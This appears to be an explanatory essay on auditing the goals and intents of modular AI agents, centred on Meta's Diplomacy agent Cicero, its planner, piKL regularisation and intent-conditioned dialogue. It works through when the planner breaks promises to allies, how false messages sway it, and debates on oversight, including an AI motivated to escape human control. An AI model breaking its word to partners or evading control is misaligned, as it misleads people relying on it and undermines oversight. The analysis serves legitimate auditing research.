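# Auditing explicit objectives and intents in modular AI agents

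## Cicero, modular agents and what it means to audit a goal

A modular AI agent consists of separately trained or programmed parts that pass defined data to one another. In some of these agents, one part contains the goal and another the plan for the next step, so an auditor can inspect those parts to see what the agent is pursuing. An end-to-end model, by contrast, is a single trained network that maps inputs to actions, and any goal that shapes its behaviour is somewhere in its weights, without a label. Auditing an agent's goals means finding out what the agent pursues and checking whether the part labelled as the goal actually governs what the agent does.

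Cicero, an agent Meta announced in November 2022, plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with human players in ordinary English. Meta released Cicero's code and a long technical supplement, so outsiders can follow in detail what each part does.

### The game

Diplomacy is a board game from the 1950s that involves no dice. Seven players, each running a European power of the years before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres, marked regions of the map that each sustain one army or fleet. Each turn, the players first talk privately in pairs about anything they like, and their promises are not binding. Then they all submit their orders at the same time. Each order tells one unit to hold, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit, or carry an army across the sea. When two equally strong forces contest a region, usually neither gets in. A player working alone therefore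 makes little progress and needs support from other players' units, which those players may promise in the talks and then withhold in their orders.

A player who takes 18 centres wins outright and scores 100%. Most games end without such a winner. In that case, in the games Cicero played, which stopped after the game year 1908, a player with n centres received a share of the score equal to n² divided by the sum of the squares of all seven players' centre counts. If four survivors hold 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, they score about 44%, 31%, 20% and 5%. Because the counts are squared, a leader gains more from one extra centre than a small power does.

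### How Cicero plays

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent that combines a planner with a language model. The planner predicts what every player is likely to order, given the board and the conversations so far, and picks the orders that should serve Cicero best given those predictions. It passes the planned orders for Cicero and for the player Cicero is writing to on to the dialogue model, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that Meta trained further on messages from about 40,000 human games. The dialogue model writes candidate messages to fit the plan, and a series of filters discards those that look nonsensical, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's prospects. Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it submits the orders from its latest plan.

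Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league and sent 5,277 messages. Its mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents; an equal split among seven players would give each 14.3%. It came second among the 19 participants who played five or more games. Its opponents did not know they were playing with an AI agent, and negotiation rounds lasted only five minutes, which Bakhtin and colleagues suspect helped Cicero's mistakes pass for human ones. Critics later accused Cicero of lying to its partners.

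Newer systems play the same game with fewer specialised parts. *DipLLM* (2025) presents a language model fine-tuned for the dialogue-free variant, which can output orders directly without searching over alternatives during play. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a framework in which off-the-shelf language models play the full game, including negotiation, without Diplomacy-specific training. When a network maps the board directly to orders, an overseer can see the board position and the resulting orders. With Cicero, the overseer can also inspect the predictions for the other players, the expected score of each option and the plan behind each message.

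### Objectives and intents

An *objective* is what the agent's choices are meant to maximise or bring about. Cicero's objective is a share of the final score. An *intent* is much narrower. In Cicero, it is the set of planned orders, for the agent and the player it is talking to, that the dialogue model receives before it writes a message. A *policy* is a probability distribution over actions in a given situation. France's policy for an army in Paris might be to move to Burgundy with probability 0.7 and hold with probability 0.3. A *value function* estimates how much of the objective a player will obtain from a given state. Cicero's is a neural network that takes in the board and recent orders and returns an expected final score for each of the seven players.

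An agent's intent can be easy to read while its objective remains unclear. Suppose the agent plays Italy and intends to move from Greece into Bulgaria with Austrian support. Given an intent of this kind, the dialogue model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?", an example from Bakhtin and colleagues. Anyone who knows the game can understand the plan. But the same orders would suit both an agent that wants the highest possible score and one that wants to ruin Turkey whatever happens to Italy, and an observer couldn't tell them apart from this one turn. The difference would show later, perhaps when Italy could hurt Turkey by giving up its own centres.

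That gap matters because overseers want several things from an audit. They want to know what the agent pursues, and they want an explanation when something has gone wrong. If an ally complains that Cicero attacked him, a log of intents could show whether the attack was already planned when Cicero sent its friendly message. Overseers also want to predict what the agent will do next. The intent helps with this for only a turn or two, because it covers only the next round of moves, so predicting further ahead requires the objective. If overseers dislike what they find, they also want to change it and see the behaviour change too.

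### Four questions for every component

Four questions cover these uses. Is the component *legible*, meaning that a person can read and understand its content? Is it *faithful*, meaning that its content actually drives the behaviour attributed to it? Is it *complete*, meaning that no goal outside it shapes behaviour? Is it *settable*, meaning that changing its content changes behaviour in the expected way? These properties are separate, and Cicero provides an example of a problem with each.

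The value network clearly affects play, but it is hard to interpret. It supplies every value estimate the planner uses. When Bakhtin and colleagues removed the models trained by reinforcement learning and planned with a value function learned from human games alone, Cicero's average score against six agents that imitate human play fell from 32.0% to 25.8%. For any position, however, the network outputs only seven expected scores. An overseer who sees Italy's score rise from 0.19 to 0.21 after a move cannot tell from these numbers whether the position improved because Turkey is weak or because Austria is now exposed.

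Intents have the opposite profile. They are lists of orders in the game's standard notation, which anyone who knows the map can read. But the dialogue model sometimes writes a message that contradicts the intent it received. Expert annotators found 20 such mismatches among 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero played against people. Intents are a much more faithful guide to Cicero's moves than to its messages, because Cicero submits its latest intent as its orders.

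Silence also carries meaning in Diplomacy, and the intents do not fully control it. A separate model, the message scheduler, determines whether Cicero writes to a given player. Meta trained it to imitate human habits from the conversation and the board, and it never receives the intents. An overseer could understand every intent and still not learn from them why Cicero left an ally without an answer. Bakhtin and colleagues recognised that this could make Cicero write too little, so they added hand-written rules, one of which prompts a message when the first plan of the turn has the two players cooperating.

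An imitated habit of timing outside the labelled component is a minor finding. A learned preference for certain kinds of ally would be more serious, and it could be in many places. The supplement lists eleven kinds of learned model, seven of which run during play, and one of those seven is an ensemble of sixteen classifiers.

Setting an intent works well for ordinary plans. In one position with Cicero as England, Bakhtin and colleagues gave the dialogue model different intents and compared the messages. Cicero asked France for support when the plan was to land an English army in Belgium with French help, and offered support when the plan was to help France into Belgium. Setting an intent is less dependable when the plan is to attack the player Cicero is writing to. People rarely announce an attack to its victim, so the training messages contain few examples. An overseer can still write such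 an intent into the slot and read it back, but has less reason to expect a message that follows from it.

### Why Meta split the agent

Meta separated Cicero's planner from its dialogue model to improve the agent's play and its messages, not to help auditors. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that a model that only imitates human messages cannot outdo them, whereas a planner can look for proposals that help both the speaker and the listener. They add that a dialogue model given a set of legal, sensible orders no longer has to learn by itself which orders are legal or sensible. Two expert players from the author team, who did not know which model had written which message, rated messages in 126 positions. They marked 37% of the intent-conditioned messages as notably high quality, against 29% from a version trained without intents. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives a similar account and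 says that control through plans makes the agent better at coordinating with other players and persuading them.

Cicero was kept close to human play partly because earlier agents that learned to communicate purely by self-play had developed language that people could not interpret. This is the closest its design comes to a concern with legibility, but the concern was with legibility to the other players rather than to auditors.

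Cicero's intents were designed for playing Diplomacy, which limits what an overseer can see. The designers considered richer intents that would also have specified a message's tone or the actions of third parties. They decided against them because such intents are harder to annotate in human messages, harder for the planner to select, and more likely to push the dialogue model outside its training data. Those are good engineering reasons, but someone checking for manipulation might have wanted tone and third parties most of all. Meta itself counted reliably aligning language models with specific intentions among the problems still open.

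### Does separation help an overseer?

Researchers disagree about how far a design like this would help with more capable systems. In *The open agency model*, Eric Drexler argues for separating the roles, with some models generating plans, others criticising them and others carrying them out, while people choose among the proposals. A plan that one component writes for another has to be in a form the other can use, and Drexler expects that people will often be able to read it too, "with caveats". Cicero's intents fit this description closely. Diplomacy is a board game, however, and Drexler thinks single, undivided agents may be efficient and unproblematic for such narrow tasks. He recommends separation for long projects such as building a factory.

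Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when Cicero appeared, has proposed a more specific design. LeCun (2023) sketches an agent with separate modules for perception, prediction, cost and action. It searches for the sequence of actions that minimises a task objective together with "guardrail" objectives, which are fixed terms meant to ensure safety. The aims in LeCun (2024) include making such systems controllable and safe by design rather than by fine-tuning. On this view, the overseer's best protection is a goal that people wrote and training cannot alter.

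The opposing claim is that goals end up in the learned parts anyway. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, replied to Drexler's earlier work on dividing AI into services that either the separate parts lack what matters most about intelligence, or one of them contains enough of it to raise the whole alignment problem again. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, an essay much more favorable to separation, suggests how the second could happen. It divides an agent into goals, planning capacity, awareness of its situation and the means to act, and finds no obstacle in principle to a planner without goals of its own. In practice, it warns, developers who train a strong general-purpose planner may accidentally build in some goal-directedness, and ulterior motives could then distort the plans.

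Steven Byrnes raises a different objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argues that nobody yet knows how to specify a cost module that gives strong reason to expect a controllable agent, and that LeCun's own suggestions would probably produce one motivated to escape human control. Even if an agent's owners could fully read and set its goal component, they might have no safe setting to choose.

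Drexler's argument is mostly about what passes between components, and Soares's is about what happens inside one, so both could be right about the same agent. In a small way, both are right about Cicero. Its planner passes readable intents to the dialogue model, and people wrote the scoring rule. But training produced the network that evaluates a particular board under that rule, and training on human games produced the model of how people play that the planner relies on. How useful a readable plan is therefore depends on what an overseer can establish about the learned parts behind it. A commenter on Drexler's post concluded that a written plan is insufficient evidence in any architecture, and that auditors should also examine the network's internal activity as it produced the plan, for signs that the plan is deceptive.

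## How Cicero's planner represents what it is trying to achieve

Cicero's objective is spread over five components, and every choice of orders depends on all of them. People wrote three: the scoring rule, the search procedure that compares possible orders, and a number, λ (lambda), that sets how strongly the planner favours human-like play. Training produced the other two, the value network and the *anchor policy*, a model that imitates what people would do in the same situation.

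### What the scoring rule rewards

The scoring rule is the easiest part to read, and some of Cicero's preferences follow from it by arithmetic. If five survivors hold 10, 8, 7, 5 and 4 centres, the squares of those counts add up to 254, so the leader's share is 100/254, or 39.4%. If the leader takes a centre from the second player, the counts become 11, 7, 7, 5 and 4, and the leader's share rises to 121/260, or 46.5%. Taking the centre from the weakest player instead raises it to 121/268, or 45.1%. The first option gives a larger share because a large power's square falls by more when it loses a centre (from 64 to 49) than a small power's does (from 16 to 9), which leaves a smaller total to divide by.

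The rule therefore favours attacking the strongest rival, although that is not an explicit goal. The score also jumps when a player wins: a player with 17 centres against rivals with 9 and 8 scores 66.6%, and one more centre raises that to 100%, so the player's allies have good reason to worry. The rule has no term for promises, alliances or other players' welfare. If Cicero keeps its word when it could gain by breaking it, the reason must lie elsewhere in the planner.

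### From a conversation to a set of orders

The planner treats each turn as a small game of its own, and the value network scores the board that results.

The planner starts with the anchor policy, a language model trained on human games. For each other player, this model estimates which orders people would probably give, based on the board, the recent moves and Cicero's private conversation with that player. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with several units has far too many combinations to compare. For each player, the planner therefore takes 30 candidate sets of orders from the anchor policy and 30 from a model trained by self-play that takes less compute to run, then keeps the 35 sets that the anchor policy rates most likely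 (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

The planner then predicts what each player will do, considering Cicero and one other player at a time because conversations are private. If Cicero, as Italy, tells Austria about a move to Venice, the prediction for France shouldn't change. For each pair, the planner runs 256 rounds of a procedure called piKL, which starts from how humans tend to play and shifts probability towards orders that would benefit the player giving them.

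Bakhtin and colleagues show the effect in a position where Cicero, playing France, has offered England a truce. When England accepts, the planner predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw its fleet, and Cicero pulls back too. When England replies that it can't trust Cicero, the planner predicts about a 90% chance of an attack, and Cicero attacks as well. In another version, England offers to leave if Cicero moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

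Predictions made in pairs don't account for what the other players have told each other. Germany may have promised France support into either the Ruhr or Munich. Cicero can't determine which, but the two countries' orders should match. The planner therefore draws 1,000 combinations of orders from the separate predictions, and gives more weight to combinations whose orders are more likely together than separately under the self-play model. It then chooses the orders that give Cicero the best result against this weighted set, with a small adjustment for how human-like they are. Those orders also go into the intent for Cicero's next message.

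Cicero plans only one turn ahead. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it reasons about dialogue purely in terms of the current turn's orders, and does not model how its messages affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The published planner has no step for working out that Cicero will need a particular player later and then devising a strategy to win that player's favour, although Meta's announcement said Cicero could do this. If Cicero seems to cultivate an ally over several game years, the cause is probably the value network's estimates or habits that its models learned from people, and an auditor would not find the strategy in a plan.

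### How piKL weighs score against human habits

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL to deal with two kinds of failure. Agents that only imitate expert players tend to play worse than those players, and agents that learn purely by search and self-play become hard for people to understand and coordinate with. piKL assumes that each player wants a high score and also wants to stay close to normal human play. A player with policy π receives the utility

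U = u − λ · KL(π, τ)

Here u is the player's expected score, given what the others are likely to do, and τ (tau) is the anchor policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ. It is the average of log(π(a)/τ(a)) over all sets of orders a, weighted by their probabilities under π. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows large when π often picks orders that are very unlikely under τ.

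piKL finds the policies in rounds. In each round it works out Q(a), the expected score of each set of orders against the other players' policies so far, and computes

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

It mixes the result into a running average and repeats. Under the formula, when one action's expected score is λ higher than another's, the odds of choosing it over the other are about 2.7 times what human habit alone would predict. As λ grows, piKL's predictions shift from a player who goes after the score to one who does what people usually do.

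Real players differ in this respect, so Cicero's planner draws λ at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3 when it makes predictions. This modified version of piKL, called DiL-piKL, allows for both opponents who stick closely to what their messages imply and opportunists.

For its own orders, Cicero needs a single choice and not a set of probabilities. The KL divergence of a policy that always plays a is simply −log τ(a), so the same utility turns into the planner's final rule:

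choose the a that maximises u(a) + λ · log τ(a), with λ = 0.003

The second term penalizes unusual orders, since the logarithm of a probability is never positive. The penalty is small, so orders that are ten times less likely under the anchor policy need to bring only 0.7 percentage points more of the final score to make up for it.

### When the planner breaks a promise

Suppose Cicero has promised support to a neighbour. In this invented example, keeping the promise has an expected score of 0.30, and the anchor policy gives those orders a probability of 0.60. Breaking it has an expected score of 0.32 and a probability of 0.02. At λ = 0.003, after the penalty for unlikely orders, keeping the promise is worth 0.2985 and breaking it is worth 0.3083, so the planner breaks it. Breaking the promise raises the expected score by 0.02 but adds a penalty of λ · log(0.60/0.02), or about 3.4λ. The two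 are equal when λ is about 0.0059, and above that value the planner keeps its promise.

An auditor who has logs of u and τ could repeat this calculation for any of Cicero's decisions to see how close the decision was and which term determined it. The auditor would also need the right value of λ, which is not always 0.003. Brown and colleagues multiply λ by a factor that grows with the uncertainty of the position. The factor is about 1 when a player's estimated score has a standard deviation of 0.05, and about 2 when it is 0.10. They also multiply λ by ten on the first turn of the game. They say these adjustments apply to "all" λ values. If that includes the λ for Cicero's own choice, the planner in the example would keep its promise by a narrow margin in the more uncertain position, where λ is 0.006, and by a comfortable margin on the first turn.

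τ measures how likely a person would be to give these orders after this conversation. People usually do what they have just agreed to do, so promised orders tend to have a high τ, which can make the anchor term look like a preference for honesty. If people typically betrayed their allies in some situation, such as the last turn before the game ends, τ would be higher for the betrayal and the same term would push Cicero towards it.

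Other players can also move τ by lying. Brown and colleagues describe a position in which Cicero plays England and the imitation model gives a probability of about 94% to it convoying an army to Norway. Russia then writes "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", although England never agreed to anything, and the model now gives 85% to a convoy to Belgium. It learned this correlation from human games, where such messages mostly follow real agreements. Brown and colleagues say that planning "eliminates this weakness", but the final rule suggests that planning only reduces it. If Norway kept a probability of 5%, it would need to be worth only about 0.9 percentage points more than Belgium for the planner to choose it despite the message. In a closer decision, the false thanks could still change the planner's choice.

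The anchor policy has most influence when the score no longer matters. In a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, Cicero's developers, posting as MetaAI_Official, explained that Cicero always tries to maximise its own score, but that when every action has the same expected value, for instance because it is certain to lose, it just plays in a human-like way, which may include retaliating against players who attacked it. This retaliation comes from the human games in the training data, not from the scoring rule, though an observer could easily mistake it for a grudge or a deliberate policy of deterrence.

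Cicero's planner also gives less weight to what Cicero has said than it assumes other players give to what they have said. All but one of the six λ values it uses for predictions are larger than 0.003, the value it uses for Cicero's own moves. If a neighbour faces the same choice as in the example, with the same u and τ, piKL gives a probability of about 38%, averaged over the six values, that the neighbour breaks the promise. Cicero, in the neighbour's place, breaks it every time. Bakhtin and colleagues say they chose the smaller λ to give Cicero leeway when the most human-like action was a poor one. This setting also makes Cicero a less reliable partner than it predicts other players to be.

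### How self-play trains the value network

Nobody can calculate the final shares in the middle of a game, so the value network has to estimate u. Human games alone are poor training data for it, because Meta had only about 100,000 final results and each one is a very noisy sign of how good an earlier position was. Self-play can supply any number of games, but agents that train only against copies of themselves may settle on conventions that no human shares, which would make their estimates wrong for games with people.

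Meta's answer was to run a simplified piKL inside self-play. On each turn of a practice game, the program computes a joint policy for all seven players that balances their expected scores against a fixed model of human play, with λ = 0.03. It samples orders from this policy, looks one turn ahead and averages the value network's estimates for the boards that could follow. Training then moves the network's estimate for the current board towards that average by reducing the error

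½ · (V(s) − Σ σ(a) · V(s′))²

where V(s) is the estimate for the current board, σ(a) is the probability of the joint orders a, and s′ is the board they lead to. Finished games have real scores. Over many games, information about the scoring rule therefore spreads from the last turn back to earlier ones. A second network learns the joint policy alongside and becomes the self-play model that the planner uses to propose orders and weight combinations.

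The practice games contain no conversation, because simulating it would have taken an enormous amount of computation. Meta relied instead on the traces that private talks leave in human moves. If neighbours often act together, a model of everyone's joint orders can learn the pattern without any messages as input. Brown and colleagues tested whether this helped and found that an agent with Cicero's value function scored 55% against six imitation agents that coordinated their orders, compared with 47% when its value function was trained on the assumption that players act independently. In a population of agents that did act independently, Cicero's value function scored 22% and the alternative scored 26%.

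The network's estimates depend on assumptions about how the game will continue. An estimate of 0.21 for Italy means roughly that Italy can expect 21% of the score if every player, including Italy, keeps playing like the agents in training. Those agents had a λ ten times larger than the one Cicero uses to choose its own orders, so the estimates assume that Cicero will play more like a human in later turns than it does now.

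### What the anchor changes in play

The anchor's effect is easier to see in no-press Diplomacy, the version without conversation, because researchers have trained agents for it both with and without an anchor. DORA learned by self-play without any human data. DNVI began with networks trained to imitate people but had no human anchor afterwards. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues compared them with Diplodocus, an agent they trained with a human anchor throughout. All of these agents had the same objective, a share of the score. In games against a mixed population of agents, DORA averaged 13% and DNVI 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%.

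In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, the two Diplodocus agents averaged scores of 26% and 27% over 50 games each, and DORA averaged 13%. With margins of error of about four points, the results show that Diplodocus did better than DORA, but not whether it did better than the best human players. DORA also used a different search method, so the scores don't show how much of its gap with Diplodocus is due to the anchor. In another comparison, all the agents used the same search and differed only in their training. DORA and DNVI still scored far worse than Diplodocus against human-like opponents, and their moves became less like human moves as training went on.

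Three expert players reviewed anonymised games from the tournament and described how DORA played. It attacked Italy when Italy was its only ally, and one expert thought it failed to allow for people being vindictive. An agent can have exactly the same objective as Cicero and still be a bad ally, so an overseer who knew only the scoring rule could not have predicted how DORA would treat its partners.

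It is less clear how much the strength of the anchor matters. The two versions of Diplodocus differed in the λ values used in training. One expert most wanted to work with Diplodocus-Low, whose range included a much smaller λ, and least wanted to work with Diplodocus-High, which seemed "very much in it for itself". Another preferred Diplodocus-High and called Diplodocus-Low very weak. Each expert had seen only seven games per agent, too few to show that the training λ gives an agent a stable character.

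Anchoring a search more strongly to a model of human play doesn't always weaken it. In chess, Jacob and colleagues combined a model that imitates players rated about 1900 with a search whose tie to the model they could adjust. The model alone predicted 53.2% of those players' moves. Adding search with a moderate tie raised the figure to 54.3%, while the loosest tie tested lowered it to 52.4%. Most settings also beat the model alone, some in more than 90% of games. Strong players plan ahead, so some search makes a model both stronger and more humanlike.

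*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a similar design for the cooperative card game Hanabi. It represents people of different skill with a range of λ values and trains a partner agent to respond to them. The anchor remains the same human-imitating policy throughout, to stop the agent drifting from human conventions.

### Which parts an auditor can read

The table applies the four questions to each of the five parts.

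| Part | Legible? | Faithful? | Complete? | Settable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Yes, a single formula | Before the game ends, only as far as the value network estimates it well | No, it leaves out the pull towards human play | Only partly; a new rule would need new training |
| λ | Yes, if the auditor includes the adjustments | Yes, it sets the trade-off in the final rule | No, the anchor policy also picks the candidates | Yes, at once |
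| Search procedure | Yes, as code and equations | Yes, it produces the orders | No, learned models supply its numbers | Yes, by reprogramming |
| Value network | No, only its seven outputs | Yes, its estimates drive the choice | No, the anchor can settle close decisions | Mainly by retraining |
| Anchor policy | Its probabilities, but not the reasons for them | Yes, though false messages can shift it | No, a higher score usually outweighs it | Mainly by retraining or new data |

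Meta offers the trained models for download along with the code, so outsiders can also test the learned parts. According to a copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, users must request a password for the model files, which have a separate licence.

λ is the most convenient control in the whole agent, but its reach is limited. An overseer who wanted Cicero to keep more promises could raise λ to 0.01, and in the earlier example that would work. It would also make Cicero copy ordinary human mistakes, and human betrayals where those are common. And λ has no effect on orders that never reach the comparison. Before the planner weighs any scores, the anchor policy has already cut the list to 35 candidates, so some excellent but unusual moves may drop out, and so may some unusual betrayals. Neither would appear in a log of the final choice.

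The scoring rule is harder to change than it looks, because the value network takes the scoring system as an input with only two settings. The network's estimates would have no basis under a rule that wasn't used in training. If someone added a term for the welfare of allies to the rule, Cicero's orders might not change at all until Meta retrained the network.

An auditor would have to add the self-play model to these five parts, because it proposes candidate orders and helps predict how the other players' orders fit together. The resulting list is still far shorter than any an auditor could draw up for an end-to-end model. But three of the items are neural networks, and any of them could contain a preference that nobody intended. For example, the value network might consistently overrate boards on which Turkey is weak. The planner would then target Turkey, and in the log this would look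 like an ordinary attempt to raise Cicero's score.

### Inspecting learned reward and value functions

Researchers have tried to interpret similar networks, mostly ones that represent rewards. A reward function, unlike a value function, gives only the immediate payoff of a step. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) believed they were the first to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions. They argued that a goal may be simpler to understand than the behaviour it leads to, and that this difference in difficulty will grow as agents become more capable.

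Michaud and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the reward in a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. They computed a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the output, and found that the picture from before the move had little effect, even though the true rule needs it to locate the goal. They suspected that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is, since an agent standing on the block hides it. To check, they built pictures that could not occur in the game. The network gave a reward close to 1 when there was no goal, and close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent was on one of them.

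In the Atari game Seaquest, a learned reward depended mostly on the score display. A reward model for Breakout attended to the ball instead, because the score there updates one step too late to be useful.

The methods were much less helpful in predicting what an agent would do. A new agent trained on the faulty grid-world reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even with a second goal on the board. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the flaw would matter in a world with an object that removes all goals, because the agent would head straight for it. Some large differences between reward functions don't affect behaviour, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number, but a small change that swaps the best and second-best outcomes can alter it a great deal. Michaud and colleagues warned that their methods could create a false sense of security. Even an agent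 trained on a correct reward can learn to pursue something else that coincided with that reward in training, a problem known as goal misgeneralisation.

Other researchers, some of them years earlier, have tried to make the reward itself easier to read. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) describes methods that learn rewards as decision trees or logical formulas, and others that simplify a neural reward into an equivalent one. It notes that these readable forms can reduce performance. Its own method works for any type of reward function. It leaves the network unchanged and explains it afterwards by contrasting the rewards for alternative courses of action.

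Cicero's value network would suit such methods in some ways. Its input is a board with 81 locations and a few features for each, so an auditor could remove one Turkish fleet, or give one of Austria's centres to Italy, and see how the seven estimates change. Cicero's true objective is also known, whereas Michaud and colleagues assumed it would be missing in realistic cases. On the final boards of a game, the network's estimates should match the sum-of-squares formula almost exactly. For earlier boards, an auditor could play the game out many times and compare the average result with the estimate, though that average would depend on who played the other six powers.

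The scale of the estimates also needs checking. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the behaviour of an agent that only maximises reward, but in Cicero's final rule, multiplying u by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. If the network exaggerated the differences between boards, Cicero would break more promises than you would expect from its published λ, even if the network ranked every board correctly.

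## How intents control what Cicero says

The dialogue model writes each message from the intent that the planner passes to it. Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the set of actions that the sender and recipient will most likely take, in the current turn and several future ones, if no further dialogue follows the message.

This definition leaves out much of what people normally mean by an intention. In one example, England writes to France "Alright, I'll support you in", and the intent is that the English fleet in the North Sea supports the French army's move from Belgium to Holland. England might want a lasting alliance, or it might want the French army out of Belgium so that it can take Belgium next year. The intent would be the same in both cases. (*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), an outside audit of Cicero, uses "initial intents" for something else: the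 orders players enter before any communication.)

The dialogue model learns p(y | x, z), the probability of a message y given the situation x and the intent z. The situation includes the board, recent orders, the writer's conversations with all six other players, and a rating of the writer's skill from 1 to 5. During play, Meta fixed the rating at 5 so that the model would imitate better players. The way people write can then be split into two factors:

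p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) · p(z | x), summed over all intents z

Here p(z | x) describes which plans people tend to talk about, and p(y | x, z) describes how they put a given plan into words. Meta kept p(y | x, z) but replaced p(z | x) with a planner. Cicero therefore chooses what to do by calculation, but when it writes, it largely follows human habit in what it emphasises, softens or leaves out.

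### Labelling the training messages

Records of human games contain messages and orders, but nothing that links a message to a plan. Meta therefore trained a separate *intent model* to predict the two players' orders from their conversation, and used its predictions to label each message. Bakhtin and colleagues decided against using the orders the players submitted at the end of the turn, because players lie and because later messages change their plans. With those labels, the dialogue model could have learned that people who plan to attack Belgium often write that they won't.

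To keep lies from confusing the intent model, Meta removed suspicious turns from its training data. Nobody had recorded who lied, so Bakhtin and colleagues used a dialogue model as a lie detector. They gave each turn a lie score

L = max over players i, j of Σ P(i sends m to j | next turn's board, this turn's conversation)

where the sum runs over a set of accusations m, such as "you lied to me last turn". If the dialogue model expects an accusation like this at the start of the next turn, someone has probably broken their word. Meta removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and called the rest "truthful". The label is generous. A lie that nobody would notice or complain about gets a low score and stays in the data, and the 5% is a cut-off, not an estimate of how often people lie.

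The intent model also has to label each message as if it were the last one. It receives the conversation up to that point, followed by two invented messages in which each player tells the other "I've entered those orders," which makes it look as if the two have just agreed. To predict the recipient's orders, the model receives only the conversation between these two players, so the recipient's deals with others don't affect the label.

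The Cicero team tested the labels on 194 messages, such as "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", which they had marked by hand with the orders mentioned. A simple version of the intent model included the right orders in 77% of cases. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreement raised it to 93%, and removing the suspected lies raised it to 97%, a gain of about eight messages in the last step.

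A score of 97% shows that the labels usually contain the orders a message talks about, but not that the rest of the label is right. An intent covers every unit of both players, while a message may mention only one unit, and the label doesn't mark which one. Bakhtin and colleagues considered intents that would direct a message to particular orders, but didn't adopt them.

Meta applied the 5% cut to the intent model's training data. The dialogue model still learned from the liars' messages, because the intent model labelled every message in the dialogue model's training set. This does limited harm, since the labels tend to match what the messages say. If a player wrote "I won't attack Belgium" and then attacked, the label would probably contain orders that leave Belgium alone, and the dialogue model would learn to write that sentence when the planned orders don't attack Belgium. *Ethical Implications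 of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) states that Meta excluded deceptive training data, but for the dialogue model, "relabelled" would be more accurate. The relabelling may also have helped Cicero play well. Andrew Goff, a professional Diplomacy player who worked with Meta's team, commented in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that Cicero performs better when it doesn't lie.

### Choosing an intent during play

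During a game, Cicero fills the intent from several sources. Its own orders for the current turn come from the planner, which outputs a single set so that Cicero's messages match its moves. Before planning, Cicero adds one set of orders to the planner's options from a model that predicts what people would talk about at this point in the conversation, so the planner considers at least one option that suits the dialogue.

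Cicero chooses the recipient's orders differently. A set of orders a qualifies if

π(a) ≥ 0.1 · max π(a′)

meaning that it is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely set. It must pass this test twice, once under the planner's prediction for the recipient and once under the model of what people talk about. From the orders that pass, Cicero picks the set that gives Cicero itself the highest expected score. If none pass, it uses the orders people would be most likely to mention.

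In an invented example, Cicero plays Italy and is writing to Austria. The planner gives a probability of 0.50 to Austria holding its position, 0.20 to Austria supporting an Italian attack, and 0.04 to Austria leaving Trieste. The cut-off is 0.05, so Cicero discards the last option, even though Italy would like it most. Italy's expected score is 0.21 if Austria holds and 0.24 if Austria gives support. Assuming both options also pass the second test, the intent will contain Austrian support.

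The recipient's part of this intent is closer to a request than a forecast. An overseer who read it as a forecast would conclude that Cicero expects Austria's help, but the planner assigns a hold more than twice the probability. In training, by contrast, an intent consists of the most likely actions of both players. The recipient's interests affect only which orders reach the shortlist, because the planner gives more weight to orders that benefit the player who makes them. The final choice ranks the shortlisted options purely by Cicero's score.

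### Promises about later turns

The intent also contains orders for later turns, through the next turn in which units move. Cicero gets these by giving the current turn's planned orders to the model of what people talk about and taking that model's most likely continuation, instead of having the planner choose them. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that this saved time, and that choosing the best future orders matters less because the future board is so uncertain.

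When Cicero breaks a promise about a later turn, an auditor can't conclude that it changed its plan, because it had no plan for that turn. If Cicero writes in spring that its fleet will support Austria in the fall, the log may contain a matching order for the fall, but the planner never compared that order with any alternative and doesn't carry it forward. In the fall, the planner starts again from the new board. The promise remains only as text in the conversation. That text can make the promised orders more likely under the anchor policy, but at λ = 0.003 this has only a small effect on Cicero's choice.

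The intent contains nothing beyond the next movement turn. Bakhtin and colleagues showcase several conversations, including one from a test game against members of their team. In it, Italy asks Cicero, playing Austria, about its long-term thinking, and Cicero recommends a "lepanto", an Italian attack on Turkey by sea that takes several turns to carry out. They present this as an alliance built on a longer-term strategy, but the intent behind the message could have included at most the opening moves. The dialogue model supplied the rest of the strategy from what it had learned from human players and from the conversation itself.

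*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, as saying that Cicero is designed never to intentionally backstab and that all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans. The design supports this only for Cicero's own orders in the current turn, because the messages for later turns correspond to a guess about what people would do.

### How the intent changes during a turn

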